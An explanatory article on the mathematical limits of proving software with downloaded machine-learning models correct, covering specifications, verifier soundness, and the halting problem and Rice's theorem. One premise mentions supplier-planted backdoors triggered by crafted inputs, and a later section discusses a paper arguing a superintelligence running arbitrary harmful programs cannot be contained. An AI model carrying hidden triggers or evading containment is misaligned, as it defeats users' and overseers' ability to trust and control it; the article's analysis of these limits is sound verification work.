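# Mathematical limits on proving the correctness of software built from shared machine-learning components

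## What it means to prove software correct

Formal verification uses mathematical reasoning to prove or refute that a program meets a specification, which is an exact statement of what the program must do on every allowed input. It has a long record with ordinary code. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) cites two well-known examples with machine-checked proofs: CompCert, a compiler that turns C programs into machine instructions, and seL4, the core of an operating system.

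Much software now combines its developers' own code with a downloaded machine-learning model that somebody else trained and thousands of other teams also use. People often claim that nobody can prove such systems correct mathematically. For instance, the security researcher Eerke Boiten argues in *Does current AI represent a dead end* that large neural networks do not let engineers verify parts separately and reuse the results. In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) wrote that "one cannot expect to prove system correctness" for a class of systems that includes black-box parts, and looked for failures instead.

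The claim rests on several arguments with different premises, not on a single theorem, and some of these arguments support only a much weaker claim. The differences are easiest to see in one concrete system.

### A car that brakes for itself

Suppose a car brakes on its own when something stands in the road. A camera takes a picture, a vision model reports whether the picture shows an obstacle, and control code sets the brakes. Slowing down changes the next picture, and the cycle repeats many times a second. The carmaker's engineers wrote only the control code. They downloaded the vision model, which does its arithmetic with a numerical library that many other products also use.

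Researchers have built several versions of this car in simulation. Dreossi and colleagues tried it with AlexNet and Inception-v3, two widely used image-recognition networks. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) pairs a variant of the object detector YOLO v11 with a simple controller that chooses between no, light and maximum braking.

The vision model is a neural network. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) defines a neural network as a graph whose nodes each perform an operation on numbers, so that the whole graph computes a function from lists of numbers to lists of numbers. A typical node, or unit, multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum, z, through an activation function. The most popular activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(0,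 z), the larger of zero and the sum. A network of such units, called a ReLU network, computes a piecewise linear function, something like a surface of flat facets that meet at creases. In the car, the network takes the picture's pixel values as input and outputs a score for "obstacle".

A training program adjusts the network's weights until its outputs fit a set of examples well enough. Boiten points out that nearly all of what the network does comes from this training, which makes the vision model a learned component. It is also a shared component, meaning a model, dataset or library that someone makes once and others build into many systems. The numerical library is shared too, but programmers wrote it, and they can say exactly what it should return when it multiplies two matrices (up to rounding, which turns out to matter).

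The engineers downloaded a file, which needs separate software to run it. In ONNX, a common format for exchanging models, the file describes a graph of operations and stores the weights, as *Jolt Atlas* (2026) explains. The software that reads the graph and carries out the operations is often a library named ONNX Runtime, which *SAMpLE* (2026) uses to run models inside a hardware simulation. In the braking car, the shared numerical library does this. Two teams can run the same file with different libraries on different chips and get slightly different numbers. For aviation, *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between the model as it exists in the training software, an unambiguous description of that model, and the implementation on the aircraft's computer. A proof about one of them holds for another only if somebody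 shows that the two agree closely enough.

### Correct with respect to what?

A program is correct or incorrect only relative to a specification. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues write in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* that the specification for a machine-learning model usually consists of preconditions on the input and postconditions on the output. For the whole braking car, Dreossi and colleagues use a property of the system over time, namely that the distance to an obstacle ahead is always more than five metres.

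A car that never leaves the garage satisfies that property. So does a car that brakes hard on an empty motorway, even if another vehicle then hits it from behind, because the property does not cover that kind of collision. A proof is only as useful as the statement it proves, and there is no mathematical way to check that the statement captures what people wanted.

Computer scientists also distinguish partial from total correctness. A program is partially correct if every answer it returns is right, and totally correct if it also always returns an answer. Consider a program that tries the odd numbers in turn and stops at the first that equals the sum of its proper divisors. It is partially correct because any number it returns will have that property, but it is totally correct only if such a number exists. In 1949, Alan Turing proved a small program totally correct. According to Albarghouthi,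 Turing took a routine for computing factorials, proved a lemma for each instruction, and combined the lemmas into a proof that the routine always stops with the factorial of its input.

The braking software as a whole should keep running while the car is moving, so the requirement to finish applies to each cycle. Every picture must lead to a braking command in time. Proving that learned components finish is rarely the hard part of verifying them. An ordinary feed-forward network, for example, has no loops in its graph, so each run takes a fixed number of steps.

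### What a proof covers that a test does not

A test shows what a program did on the chosen inputs. For a vision model, those inputs are a tiny fraction of the possible ones. Dreossi and colleagues note that a colour picture of 1000 by 600 pixels can take 256 to the power of 1,800,000 values, a number with more than four million digits.

A proof can cover a whole set of inputs at once. Albarghouthi's first example of a network computes max(0, 2x + 1) for a single number x. Suppose the property to prove is that the output never exceeds 3 when x lies between −1 and 1. Over that range, 2x + 1 lies between −1 and 3. The ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the output lies between 0 and 3. This proves the property for infinitely many inputs without running the network on any of them.

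Ghalan and colleagues did a larger calculation of this kind for networks that steer a simulated car by camera. At points along a road, they took one picture in clear conditions and another from the same spot in fog, at night or in low sun. They blended the two at a strength between 0 (clear) and 1 (the full condition). Their verifier then bounded how much the disturbance could change the steering, on average along the road, for any combination of strengths across the points. On one road with 133 points, testing every combination of ten strengths per point would take 10^133 simulated drives, while computing one bound took a few minutes on one graphics processor.

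The calculation also revealed failures that a check of only the two endpoints would miss. For a network trained only on clear pictures, full fog moved the average steering by 0.69 times the tolerance and full low sun by 0.37 times, both apparently harmless. The largest shifts came at intermediate strengths, reaching 1.01 times the tolerance at fog strength 0.41 and 1.87 times at low-sun strength 0.60. In simulated drives, the car left its lane in both conditions. The guarantee covers only blends of those particular pictures, so it would not cover rain, for example. A proof applies to every case in the set somebody has described, including those between test cases, but to none outside it.

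A program that tries to prove or refute such properties is a verifier. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. (The definition in *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires any counterexample the verifier reports to be genuine.) A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it settles every property it is given. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a verifier that always answers "unknown" is sound.

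The interval calculation above is sound but incomplete. Suppose two ReLU units receive the same input x, and the network outputs the first minus the second. The output is always zero. But for x between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic bounds each unit between 0 and 1 and their difference between −1 and 1, because it doesn't account for the two units always being equal. A check of whether the output ever exceeds 0.5 therefore returns "unknown". Splitting the input range at 0 and 0.5 and checking the three pieces separately settles the question, since the upper bound on the difference is then at most 0.5 in each piece. But splitting the range into ever smaller pieces will never prove that the output is exactly zero.

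Splitting by whether each ReLU unit is on or off works. A unit that is off outputs zero, and a unit that is on outputs its input. In either case the network becomes a linear formula, and in this example both formulas give zero. Checking every on/off pattern makes a verifier for ReLU networks complete, but n units can have up to 2^n patterns. Practical tools combine the two ideas. Dolcetti and colleagues write that complete methods give definite verdicts but scale badly, while incomplete methods can handle larger networks but raise false alarms. A property may be true even when an incomplete verifier fails to prove it.

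### Four meanings of "cannot be proved"

Sometimes no proof exists because the property is false. Ghalan and colleagues trained another network on all four conditions, and on one of their two roads it kept its lane in fog and at night in every simulated lap. The verifier still would not certify it. The reason turned out to be real: for some patterns of fog strength that change from point to point, the steering does leave the tolerance, so no sound verifier could have certified the network. Better mathematics would not help here. The engineers need a better network or a more modest property, perhaps one that allows only fog of uniform strength. (Logicians also know of true statements that a given set of axioms cannot prove, but a false property is the far more ordinary obstacle.)

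No general procedure can prove or disprove the correctness of every program. Even the question of whether any given program will eventually stop is undecidable, and Rice's theorem extends this limit to every non-trivial question about what programs compute. These results don't rule out proofs about individual programs. Turing, for example, proved that his factorial routine stops.

A proof may also exist but take too much computing time to find. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) divided the possible distances and speeds of a braking car into 10,000 cells and tried to prove, for each, that the car stops in time. For one controller, this took 374 hours of graphics-processor time and left 3,868 cells undecided, neither proved safe nor shown unsafe by simulation. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026)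 applied a newer method to the undecided cells and settled 1,116 of them. One of its checks does not analyze the network, because a car that would lose enough speed through drag alone is safe whatever the controller does. Of the remaining 2,752 cells, some may be unsafe, and others may have proofs that nobody has had the computing time to find.

The remaining possibility is that nobody has said what to prove. An engineer wants to know that the vision model recognises every picture of a car five metres ahead. Cai and colleagues explain that this is not yet a mathematical statement, because it would need an exact description of all such pictures, in any weather, with any make of car and any background. They instead used the set of pictures that a particular image-generating network can produce, and acknowledged that safety for those pictures does not guarantee safety on the road. Albarghouthi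 makes the same point about recognising cats, and adds that people who cannot define the whole task can often state some property they want, such as that a tiny change to the picture should not change the answer.

These four situations call for different responses, and only when the property is false is the matter closed for the system at hand.

### The premises behind the claim

The case against proving systems like the braking car correct draws on six premises. Some depend on theorems and others on the current state of engineering, and a reader can reject any one and still accept the others.

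1. Specification: people use learned components for tasks that they cannot define exactly, so there is nothing complete to prove the vision model correct against.
2. Computability: no algorithm settles every question about the behaviour of every program. Whether this touches a fixed network with a fixed number of steps is another matter.
3. Cost: even where an algorithm exists, it may take too long. For ReLU networks, *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) describes the verification problem as decidable and NP-complete, which means that a method exists but that none known is fast on every instance.
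4. Composition: a proof about the vision model and another about the control code do not automatically add up to a proof about the car. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) treats such a system as four interacting parts, the sensor, the perception network, the controller and the physical dynamics, and realistic sensors are hard to model.
5. Trust in the supplier: whoever trained the downloaded model may have given it a backdoor, hidden behaviour that only inputs of the maker's own design will trigger, and the carmaker may have no practical way to find it.
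6. Match between the proved program and the running one: computers run networks with rounded, finite-precision numbers, while verifiers often treat them as functions of exact real numbers, as Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, point out. They add that ONNX still lacks a formal semantics, an exact mathematical definition of what a model file computes. A correct proof about the file may therefore fail to describe what happens in the car.

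## Learned components that have no specification

For many learned components, nobody can write a complete specification. Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, see this as the root cause of the difficulty of building systems from machine-learning models. In their captioning example, people use machine learning "exactly because we do not have a specification in the first place". If a component has no specification, "correct on every input" is undefined for it and cannot be proved.

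They compare two programs, each with three parts. The first prepares tax returns. One part works out the taxpayer's income, another works out the deductions, and the last writes the return. A return is either right or wrong, and one wrong return for valid data counts as a bug, even if the program is correct for 98% of its users. When a return is wrong, developers can check whether each part produced the right output for the input it received. If the deductions follow correctly from a wrong income figure, the income part is at fault. Repairing it may expose bugs that already existed in other parts.

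The second program writes captions for photographs. Its developers had many human-written captions but no rule that separates correct captions from incorrect ones. Human judges rate the program's captions and may disagree.

The argument combines two claims. The first is that nobody can define the right answer, even for a single photograph, which would leave nothing to prove. The second is that developers expect a learned component to get some inputs wrong even where people agree on the answers. Kästner and colleagues write that 30% accuracy would be welcome for some hard problems. Under the second claim, there can still be a specification, such as "Every photograph gets the label that people agree on." The networks that people can train don't meet that specification, but engineers can still estimate how often a network violates it.

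### A blender on a cake

The captioning program was a real system, and Nushi, Kamar and colleagues studied where its mistakes came from in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016). The program has three learned parts that run in sequence. A visual detector lists words for what it finds in the photograph, drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000, and gives each a score. A language model turns these words into the 500 most likely captions without access to the photograph. A reranker then compares the captions with the photograph and picks one.

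Kästner and colleagues describe a photograph of a diaper cake, a present made of nappies stacked like a cake, at a baby shower. The system captioned it "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The photograph showed no blender, but the detector had listed one with a score of only 0.57. The language model built an odd sentence around the word and ranked it 108th of 500, and the reranker chose that sentence anyway. Each part contributed to the mistake, but the behavior of each can be defended. A detector may be right to list a doubtful word with a low score, for example, provided that the later parts take the score into account. Nobody had specified whether they should, so there is no way to assign blame as one would in the tax program.

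Another photograph showed a teddy bear with glasses and a keyboard. The detector wrongly listed "computer", and the caption put the teddy bear on top of a computer. When the researchers replaced the list with a correct one, the caption got worse. It described a person in glasses holding a teddy bear, although the photograph contained no person. The researchers explain that the language model rated a teddy bear wearing glasses as unlikely, so it added a person to wear them.

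To see how such effects combine, Nushi and colleagues paid online workers to correct each part's output for 1,000 photographs. They then ran the rest of the system on the corrected output and had workers rate the final captions.

| What the workers corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| The detector's words for objects | 69.1% |
| The detector's words for activities | 57.1% |
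| All the detector's words | 68.0% |
| The language model's captions | 59.3% |
| The reranker's choice | 73.6% |
| All three parts | 86.9% |

The designers had expected the detector to matter most, but correcting the reranker helped more. Correcting the activity words alone didn't help at all. (The small drop could be noise, but the researchers did find cases where correct words led to captions such as "A woman holding an office".)

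This is good evidence that improving one part need not improve the whole when nobody has specified what each part must provide to the others. It is weaker evidence about proof, since nobody tried to prove anything about the system. The three-part design is also only one option, and Kästner and colleagues mention that other entrants in the same captioning competition trained a single model. A single model removes the question of which part caused an error, but a good caption remains just as hard to define.

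Kästner and colleagues acknowledge that most specifications of ordinary software are informal text covering only part of the behaviour, if they are written down at all. In their example, one plugin for the blogging software WordPress replaces the tag "[:weather:]" with a forecast, and another turns ":]" into a smiling face. If the second runs first, it destroys the tag, although each plugin does what its author intended. Few programs have complete, machine-checked specifications, so the lack of one does not by itself distinguish learned components from ordinary software. Kästner and colleagues argue instead that developers of ordinary software can in principle supply a specification when one is needed. Once they notice the plugin conflict, they can resolve it with one sentence specifying which plugin runs first, whereas they could not define a good caption this way.

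### Properties that people can write down

Partial specifications are often still possible. In the notation of *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026), a network N meets a specification with precondition Φ and postcondition Ψ if Ψ(N(x)) is true for every x that satisfies Φ. Such a specification can cover any part of the task, however small. The following five properties, where f is the network, show what partial specifications can express, but not how hard they are to check.

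Local robustness concerns the surroundings of one input, x₀. With class(x) as the label that the network gives to x, it requires that

for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, class(x) = class(x₀).

For networks that output numbers, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) instead requires f(x) to stay within a small distance δ of f(x₀). Neither version requires the answer at x₀ to be right. If the braking car's vision model misses a lorry in one picture and is robust there, it also misses the lorry in every picture within distance ε. Robustness at that picture doesn't constrain the model's answers on pictures more than ε away, which probably include the camera's view of the same lorry a second later.

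Monotonicity means that raising an input never lowers the output:

for all x and x′ with x ≤ x′, f(x) ≤ f(x′).

Here x ≤ x′ means that no entry of x exceeds the matching entry of x′. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes the annual contest for verifiers, which checks this property on networks that estimate how many records a database query will return. Broadening a query cannot reduce the number of matching records, so it should not lower the estimate. But a monotone network can still be inaccurate, for example if all its estimates are a thousand times too high.

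Non-interference comes from computer security. It splits the input into a public part x and a private part s, and requires that the private part make no difference:

for all x, s and s′, f(x, s) = f(x, s′).

The public part of the input may still reveal the secret part. For example, a lender's network can ignore an applicant's ethnicity but recover much of the same information from the postcode.

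Counterfactual fairness tries to deal with that problem. It needs a causal model, which describes how a sensitive attribute A, such as sex, affects a person's other features X. Let Y(a) be the output that the network would give if A had the value a and all the effects of A on X had followed. The network is counterfactually fair if, for every person with features x and attribute a, every alternative a′ and every output y,

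P(Y(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Y(a′) = y | X = x, A = a).

Suppose the causal model states that salary equals skill plus 5A, where A is 1 for men and 0 for women. A network that outputs the salary unchanged doesn't use A, so it satisfies non-interference. It isn't counterfactually fair, because the same man would score 5 points lower as a woman. A network that outputs salary minus 5A recovers the skill, so it is counterfactually fair, but it violates non-interference because it uses A. Someone who wants a "fair" network therefore has to choose between properties that can conflict. Dolcetti and colleagues describe a similar tension between group fairness, which compares results across groups, and individual fairness, which requires similar people to get similar results. A proof of counterfactual fairness also assumes that the causal model is correct, so it doesn't apply to the real world if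 sex affects salary in some other way.

The simplest of the five is an output range. For every x in a set D,

l ≤ f(x) ≤ u.

An engineer might use it to show that a steering command never exceeds the steering's range. Any command within that range would pass, including one that steers into a wall.

A network that ignores its input and always gives the same answer satisfies all five properties, as long as that answer lies in the permitted range. For example, a vision model that always reports a clear road satisfies them, even though it is wrong whenever the road is blocked. Proving all five properties can therefore rule out particular faults, but it does not prove that the network is correct.

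Writing these properties down for a verifier is also difficult. Cordeiro and colleagues report that, for a small input image, the one-line definition of robustness becomes a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB, the standard language for such properties. VNN-LIB could refer to only one network at a time, and properties that compare two runs, such as monotonicity and non-interference, needed special tools. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) describes a workaround that merges several networks and part of the property into one larger network that existing verifiers can handle. VNN-LIB also had no formal semantics, which Roy and colleagues set out to provide in 2026.

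### Collision tables and pedestrians

The same annual contest includes learned indexes, for which the right answer is known for every input. A learned index is a network that predicts where a record sits in a sorted database. The property to check is that its prediction error stays within a bound. A network that always gives the same answer fails this check on any large database. Engineers can state the property because the database already contains every record's correct position. Ordinary code could do the same job, but they use the network because it is fast.

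ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its networks take five measurements, such as the distance and angle to another aircraft, and choose one of five advisories: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict". Engineers trained the networks to replace a large table that already held the advice. The networks therefore have a full specification, which is to match the table at every entry and follow some fixed rule between entries. Because they are a compressed copy of the table, they will probably disagree with it somewhere, and if they do, they don't meet the specification.

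Cordeiro and colleagues describe nine narrower properties that the system's engineers wrote. Under Property 3, for instance, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, but it may advise any of the four turns. Even perfect agreement with the table would not prove the aircraft safe, because the table depends on its makers' assumptions about how aircraft move and respond.

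*Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) gives the example requirement "Always detect pedestrians". As with the pictures of a car five metres ahead, nobody can define the right set of pixel patterns. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) runs into the same obstacle with a more precise rule: if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane, the learned component shall not accelerate. The second half is easy to formalise, as the acceleration output must be at most zero. The first half is not easy to formalise because lane markings may be solid, dashed or worn, roads bend, and the light changes. *RBT4DNN* therefore uses image generators to produce pictures that fit the description and runs the component on them, which provides tests but no proof.

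They also made the rule weaker than the Virginia traffic law it is based on. The rule applies only at distances shorter than the law's minimum, and it forbids accelerating but doesn't require braking. Any component that breaks the rule therefore also breaks the law, but a component may obey the rule and still drive illegally.

A perfect definition of "pedestrian" would settle whether there is a person on the road, but it would not solve the problem, because the network receives only pixels. A life-size photograph on the back of a van could produce the same pixels as a real person. The network has to give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. The requirement applies to the whole system of street, camera and network, so a proof of it needs assumptions about what the camera can see.

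According to Cordeiro and colleagues, specifications for such networks usually cover a small region around each training example instead of all the inputs that the network will meet. Specifications for text classifiers can take a similar form. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a language model turns each sentence into a point in a 30-dimensional space. The property to be verified is that a smaller network gives the same label to every point in a box. A rewording of the sentence may be outside the box, and many points inside it may not correspond to any sentence.

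*A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) gives two reasons why people cannot specify a task. The task may be too complex, meaning that even the shortest program for checking the specification would be enormous. The paper reports a conjecture that for many tasks this program would take more than a million lines of code. People may also disagree about the specification, as they do about moderating hate speech. For tasks on which people disagree, the paper proposes specifying how they decide, much as societies have procedures for sentencing because they cannot list the right punishment for every crime. If the procedure is a vote, a programmer could then prove that the software counts the votes correctly, but not that the voters made a good choice.

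The premise of Kästner and colleagues, that learned components have no specification, holds for pedestrian detection and captioning but not for database indexes and collision tables. Whether a component can be specified depends on its task, not on whether a neural network performs it. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Spec2Weights*, where a language model wrote networks' weights directly from plain-language specifications, without training. They proved 12 of 15 networks exact on every input in a stated domain, one of them after correcting a single constant. The domain for a card-number checksum contained 10^16 inputs.

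Another of the 15 computes tax, the task that Kästner and colleagues chose as the opposite of machine learning. Its error under the 2024 rate schedule is provably at most $1.90 for incomes up to two million dollars. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary code would be simpler for a rule like this, but the result shows that a neural network can have a complete specification and nearly meet it.

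### Obtaining specifications

People still write most specifications for neural networks by hand, which *AutoSpec* (2024) describes as laborious and prone to error. When a network replaces an older algorithm, that algorithm's behavior can be used to write the specification. In *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems*, Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues (2024) observed how such algorithms behave and grouped similar observations into compact specifications. They did this for networks that choose video streaming quality or manage internet congestion, and found previously unknown weaknesses in leading models. The method needs an older algorithm that people trust. Since engineers adopt the network to outperform that algorithm, some departures from it may be improvements.

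Language models can now draft formal specifications from ordinary text. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) presents a tool that extracts requirements, discards those that cannot be checked against the available system model, and translates the rest into formal queries. It worked well in three trial scenarios. Checking that a draft preserves the meaning of the original text is harder than producing the draft.

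One easy check is whether any behaviour could satisfy the draft. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) translated requirements from aerospace, robotics and other fields into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. Of the resulting formulas, 86% passed this check but only 28% were equivalent to the reference translation, so the check detects contradictions but misses most mistranslations.

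Another check is to run a verifier on the program with the draft as its specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ordinary C programs, including 903 known to be faulty. A faithful specification should make the proof fail on a faulty program. With GPT-5.5, 727 drafts were well formed, and the proof failed for 694 of them. However, a proof can also fail because the draft is wrong or too complicated. When the researchers ran test cases, only 235 drafts matched the requirement, about a quarter of the number of faulty programs. Another 303 could not be classified, and some of those may have been faithful.

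The verifier accepted the other 33 faulty programs. In 27 of these, the language model had copied the program's mistake into the specification. A correct program from the same study shows how easily this can happen. It counts the cells in a growing diamond with the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 wrote a specification with the same formula, and the proof was immediate. It would have been just as easy if the formula had been wrong, because the specification would have contained the same error. When GPT-5.5 also had the original description, it defined the count step by step, as the description did, and the verifier could not complete the proof.

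Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, test draft specifications against examples instead of against the program. Each draft must accept hundreds of correct input-output pairs and reject ten incorrect ones. The best model passed on 28% of 164 programming problems. This understates the quality of the drafts, because a language model must also write a formal proof that the draft accepts each correct pair. Even when human experts wrote the specifications, the best model completed all of these proofs in only 30% of cases. Both studies also used models that are no longer the strongest, and Wang and colleagues switched off extended reasoning, so current systems probably do better.

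Mavridou and colleagues propose leaving the final decision to an engineer. A language model writes several precise readings of a requirement, software finds situations in which the readings differ, and the engineer accepts or rejects each one. The proposal is meant to check the readings against the engineer's intent, but they have not yet evaluated it.

Their example also shows how the original problem can return. It requires a NASA rover to eventually reach a traffic cone once it is on a path. The formula for this requirement is exact, but it contains the terms "on path" and "cone encounter". To decide when these are true, Mavridou and colleagues use CLIP, a neural network that scores how well a picture matches a phrase, and count any score above 0.4 as a match. The rover can therefore satisfy the formula by reaching something that CLIP mistakes for a cone.

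## Undecidability: what no general procedure can do

Even with an exact specification, no program can correctly decide for every program whether it meets that specification. The proof takes only a few lines. Many arguments that nobody can prove AI systems correct or safe start from this fact, but several mistakenly assume that because no procedure works for every program, no particular program can be proved correct.

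### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to decide, given the text of any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops on that input. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no single procedure always finishes with the correct answer.

Suppose that such a procedure, H, existed. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of a program p and uses H to check whether p stops when given its own text as input. D loops forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". H is therefore wrong about whether D stops when given its own text.

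Rice's theorem extends this to almost every question about what programs do. It states that no procedure can correctly decide, for all programs, whether they have a given property, if that property is semantic and non-trivial. A property is semantic if it depends only on a program's results, so two programs that give the same results on every input, and fail to finish on the same inputs, either both have it or both lack it. A property is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. For example, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it returns the square of its input. The theorem doesn't apply to whether a program has fewer than a hundred lines, because that depends on the program's text, and a procedure can check it by counting.

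The proof turns any procedure for deciding the property into a solution of the halting problem. Suppose that a program that never finishes on any input lacks the property. (If it has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.) Some other program, g, has the property. To find out whether a program p stops on an input i, we can write a program t that takes an input y, runs p on i, discards the result, and then runs g on y. If p stops on i, t gives the same results as g, so it has the property. If p runs forever on i, t never finishes on any input, so it lacks the property. Deciding whether t has the property would therefore decide whether p stops on i. Since p and i could be anything, this would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

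### All programs and one program

Both theorems concern a single procedure that has to work for all programs, and neither rules out a proof about a particular program. A single yes-or-no question about one program is never undecidable in Turing's sense. For example, the control code in the braking car either always returns a command or it doesn't, so either a procedure that always answers "yes" or one that always answers "no" gives the right answer, though neither is useful as a verifier.

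Engineers want proofs that their software is correct, but sometimes no proof exists. For any list of axioms that proves only true statements, there is a program that runs forever but that the axioms can't prove runs forever. Otherwise, we could solve the halting problem by running any given program while searching through all proofs from the axioms, until either the program stopped or we found a proof that it never would. No general procedure can do that. This is a form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Stronger axioms may settle whether that program stops, but they will leave other programs unsettled. The argument gives no reason to think that the code for a car's brakes is one of these programs, and engineers who had trouble proving it correct could write different code.

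The best-known attempt to apply these theorems to AI does not address this point. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) consider a program that runs an arbitrary program and then calls a subroutine that harms people. The outer program does harm exactly when the arbitrary program stops, so no procedure can decide for all programs whether they do harm. They then assume that a superintelligent machine could simulate any program and that its language includes a harmful operation, and conclude that nobody can contain such a machine.

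The paper drew wide press coverage when a journal published it in 2021, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge replied with *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The reply compares the situation with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is easy to predict. The paper also assumes that the machine will run arbitrary programs, and CSER answers that engineers could build an AI that doesn't.

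The assumption also implies that a machine that will run any program, including harmful ones, is unsafe, and one harmful program is enough to prove it. The undecidable task is to sort the machine's inputs into harmful and harmless ones without error. An operator could refuse every doubtful input, but Alfonseca and colleagues do not count that as containment, because their definition requires the operator to allow every harmless run.

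They acknowledge formal verification, but argue that it only suits restricted programs, whereas programmers would write a superintelligence in a language that can express any computation and give it the state of the world as input. The first reason is weak, because seL4 has a machine-checked proof even though it is written mostly in C, which can also express any computation if there is enough memory. The second is better, because a proof about behaviour in the world needs an exact description of the world, but that is a problem of specification, not of computability.

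A programmable calculator with unlimited memory could run any program, so no procedure could predict, for everything a user might type in, whether the calculation would ever end. Engineers can still prove that the off switch on a particular model always works, whatever program is running, by reasoning about the circuits around the user's program. They could not do this for every possible calculator design, but they only need to do it for the one they sell.

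The most important reply to arguments from undecidability is that engineers can choose designs they can prove correct. This reply is weaker for learned components, because training selects a network that fits the examples, whether or not anyone can prove anything about it. A carmaker that downloads a vision model gets whatever the supplier's training produced. Whether undecidability is the obstacle to proving that model correct depends on how the network runs.

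### Networks that run once and networks that run in a loop

A fixed feed-forward ReLU network always halts, and a procedure can decide its usual properties by checking every on/off pattern of its units. Linear inequalities describe the inputs that produce each pattern. If linear inequalities also describe the allowed inputs and the forbidden outputs, standard methods can check each pattern for a violation by solving a system of linear inequalities. Checking every pattern gives a definite answer, although it may take far too long.

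Decidability is less clear for networks with smooth activation functions, such as the sigmoid and tanh, because these functions involve exponentials. *Verisig* (2018) shows that a procedure can decide which outputs a sigmoid network can reach, assuming Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, still describe exact verification of such networks as depending on contested hypotheses. The difficulty concerns only exact real numbers. According to *Verisig*, the question becomes decidable once every constraint has a small margin of tolerance, which engineers would accept anyway.

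Verification can become undecidable when a neural network runs in a loop. In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) study physical systems steered by a ReLU network that repeatedly reads the system's state and issues a command. They prove that no procedure can determine, for every such system, whether it can ever reach a bad state.

Their proof uses a two-counter machine, a very simple computer that stores the number of its current instruction and two whole numbers, the counters. Each instruction adds one to a counter, subtracts one from it, or jumps to another instruction if the counter is zero. The halting problem for these machines is undecidable. Schilling and Zimmermann build a network with three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers that takes the instruction number and counters and returns their next values. The "physical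 system" only passes the outputs back as the next inputs. If the bad states are those in which the machine has reached its stop instruction, the system reaches a bad state exactly when the machine stops.

The requirement that the braking car always stay more than five metres from an obstacle is a question of this type only if "always" has no time limit. A limit of 1,000 cycles changes this, because 1,000 copies of the network and of a piecewise linear model of the car can be joined end to end into one long feed-forward computation. Even without a limit, Schilling and Zimmermann describe a search that eventually finds a failure if there is one, for many models of the physical system, including simplified ones of adaptive cruise control. But no procedure can confirm, for every safe system, that the search will never find a failure.

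A person or a program may still find such a confirmation for an individual system. One way is to find a set of states that includes every starting state, contains no bad state, and cannot be left in one cycle. By induction, the system then stays in the set forever. One cycle runs the network only once, so checking a proposed set can be decidable even though no procedure is guaranteed to find one.

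The undecidability of loops also depends on numbers with unlimited size or precision. The counters in the two-counter machine can grow forever. Bournez and colleagues get a similar result for a network only four units wide whose values stay between 0 and 1. But they store the computer's entire memory in the digits of those values, written in base 4 using only 1 and 3. An ordinary 32-bit floating-point number has room for about twelve such digits.

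Whether the undecidability theorems apply to a language model depends on how it is used. As Agarwal (2026) acknowledges in *No Certificate for Alignment*, a model with a fixed context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) and finite-precision arithmetic cannot carry out arbitrary computations, so Rice's theorem does not apply to it. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) add in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that the surrounding software stops generation after a fixed number of steps. But when developers put the same model into an agent that calls it repeatedly until the job is finished, halting is no longer guaranteed. If the agent can also write and run programs and rent more storage whenever it needs it, the theorems apply to the class of such agents just as they do to ordinary programs.

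### Finite memory and parts that always halt

Every real computer has finite memory, so the halting problem for it is decidable. A computer with M bits of memory has at most 2^M states. If a program runs without new input for more than 2^M steps, it has been in some state twice and will repeat itself forever. Running it for that long therefore decides whether it halts. If new inputs keep arriving, as they do in a car, the number of states is still finite, and a procedure can in principle explore them all.

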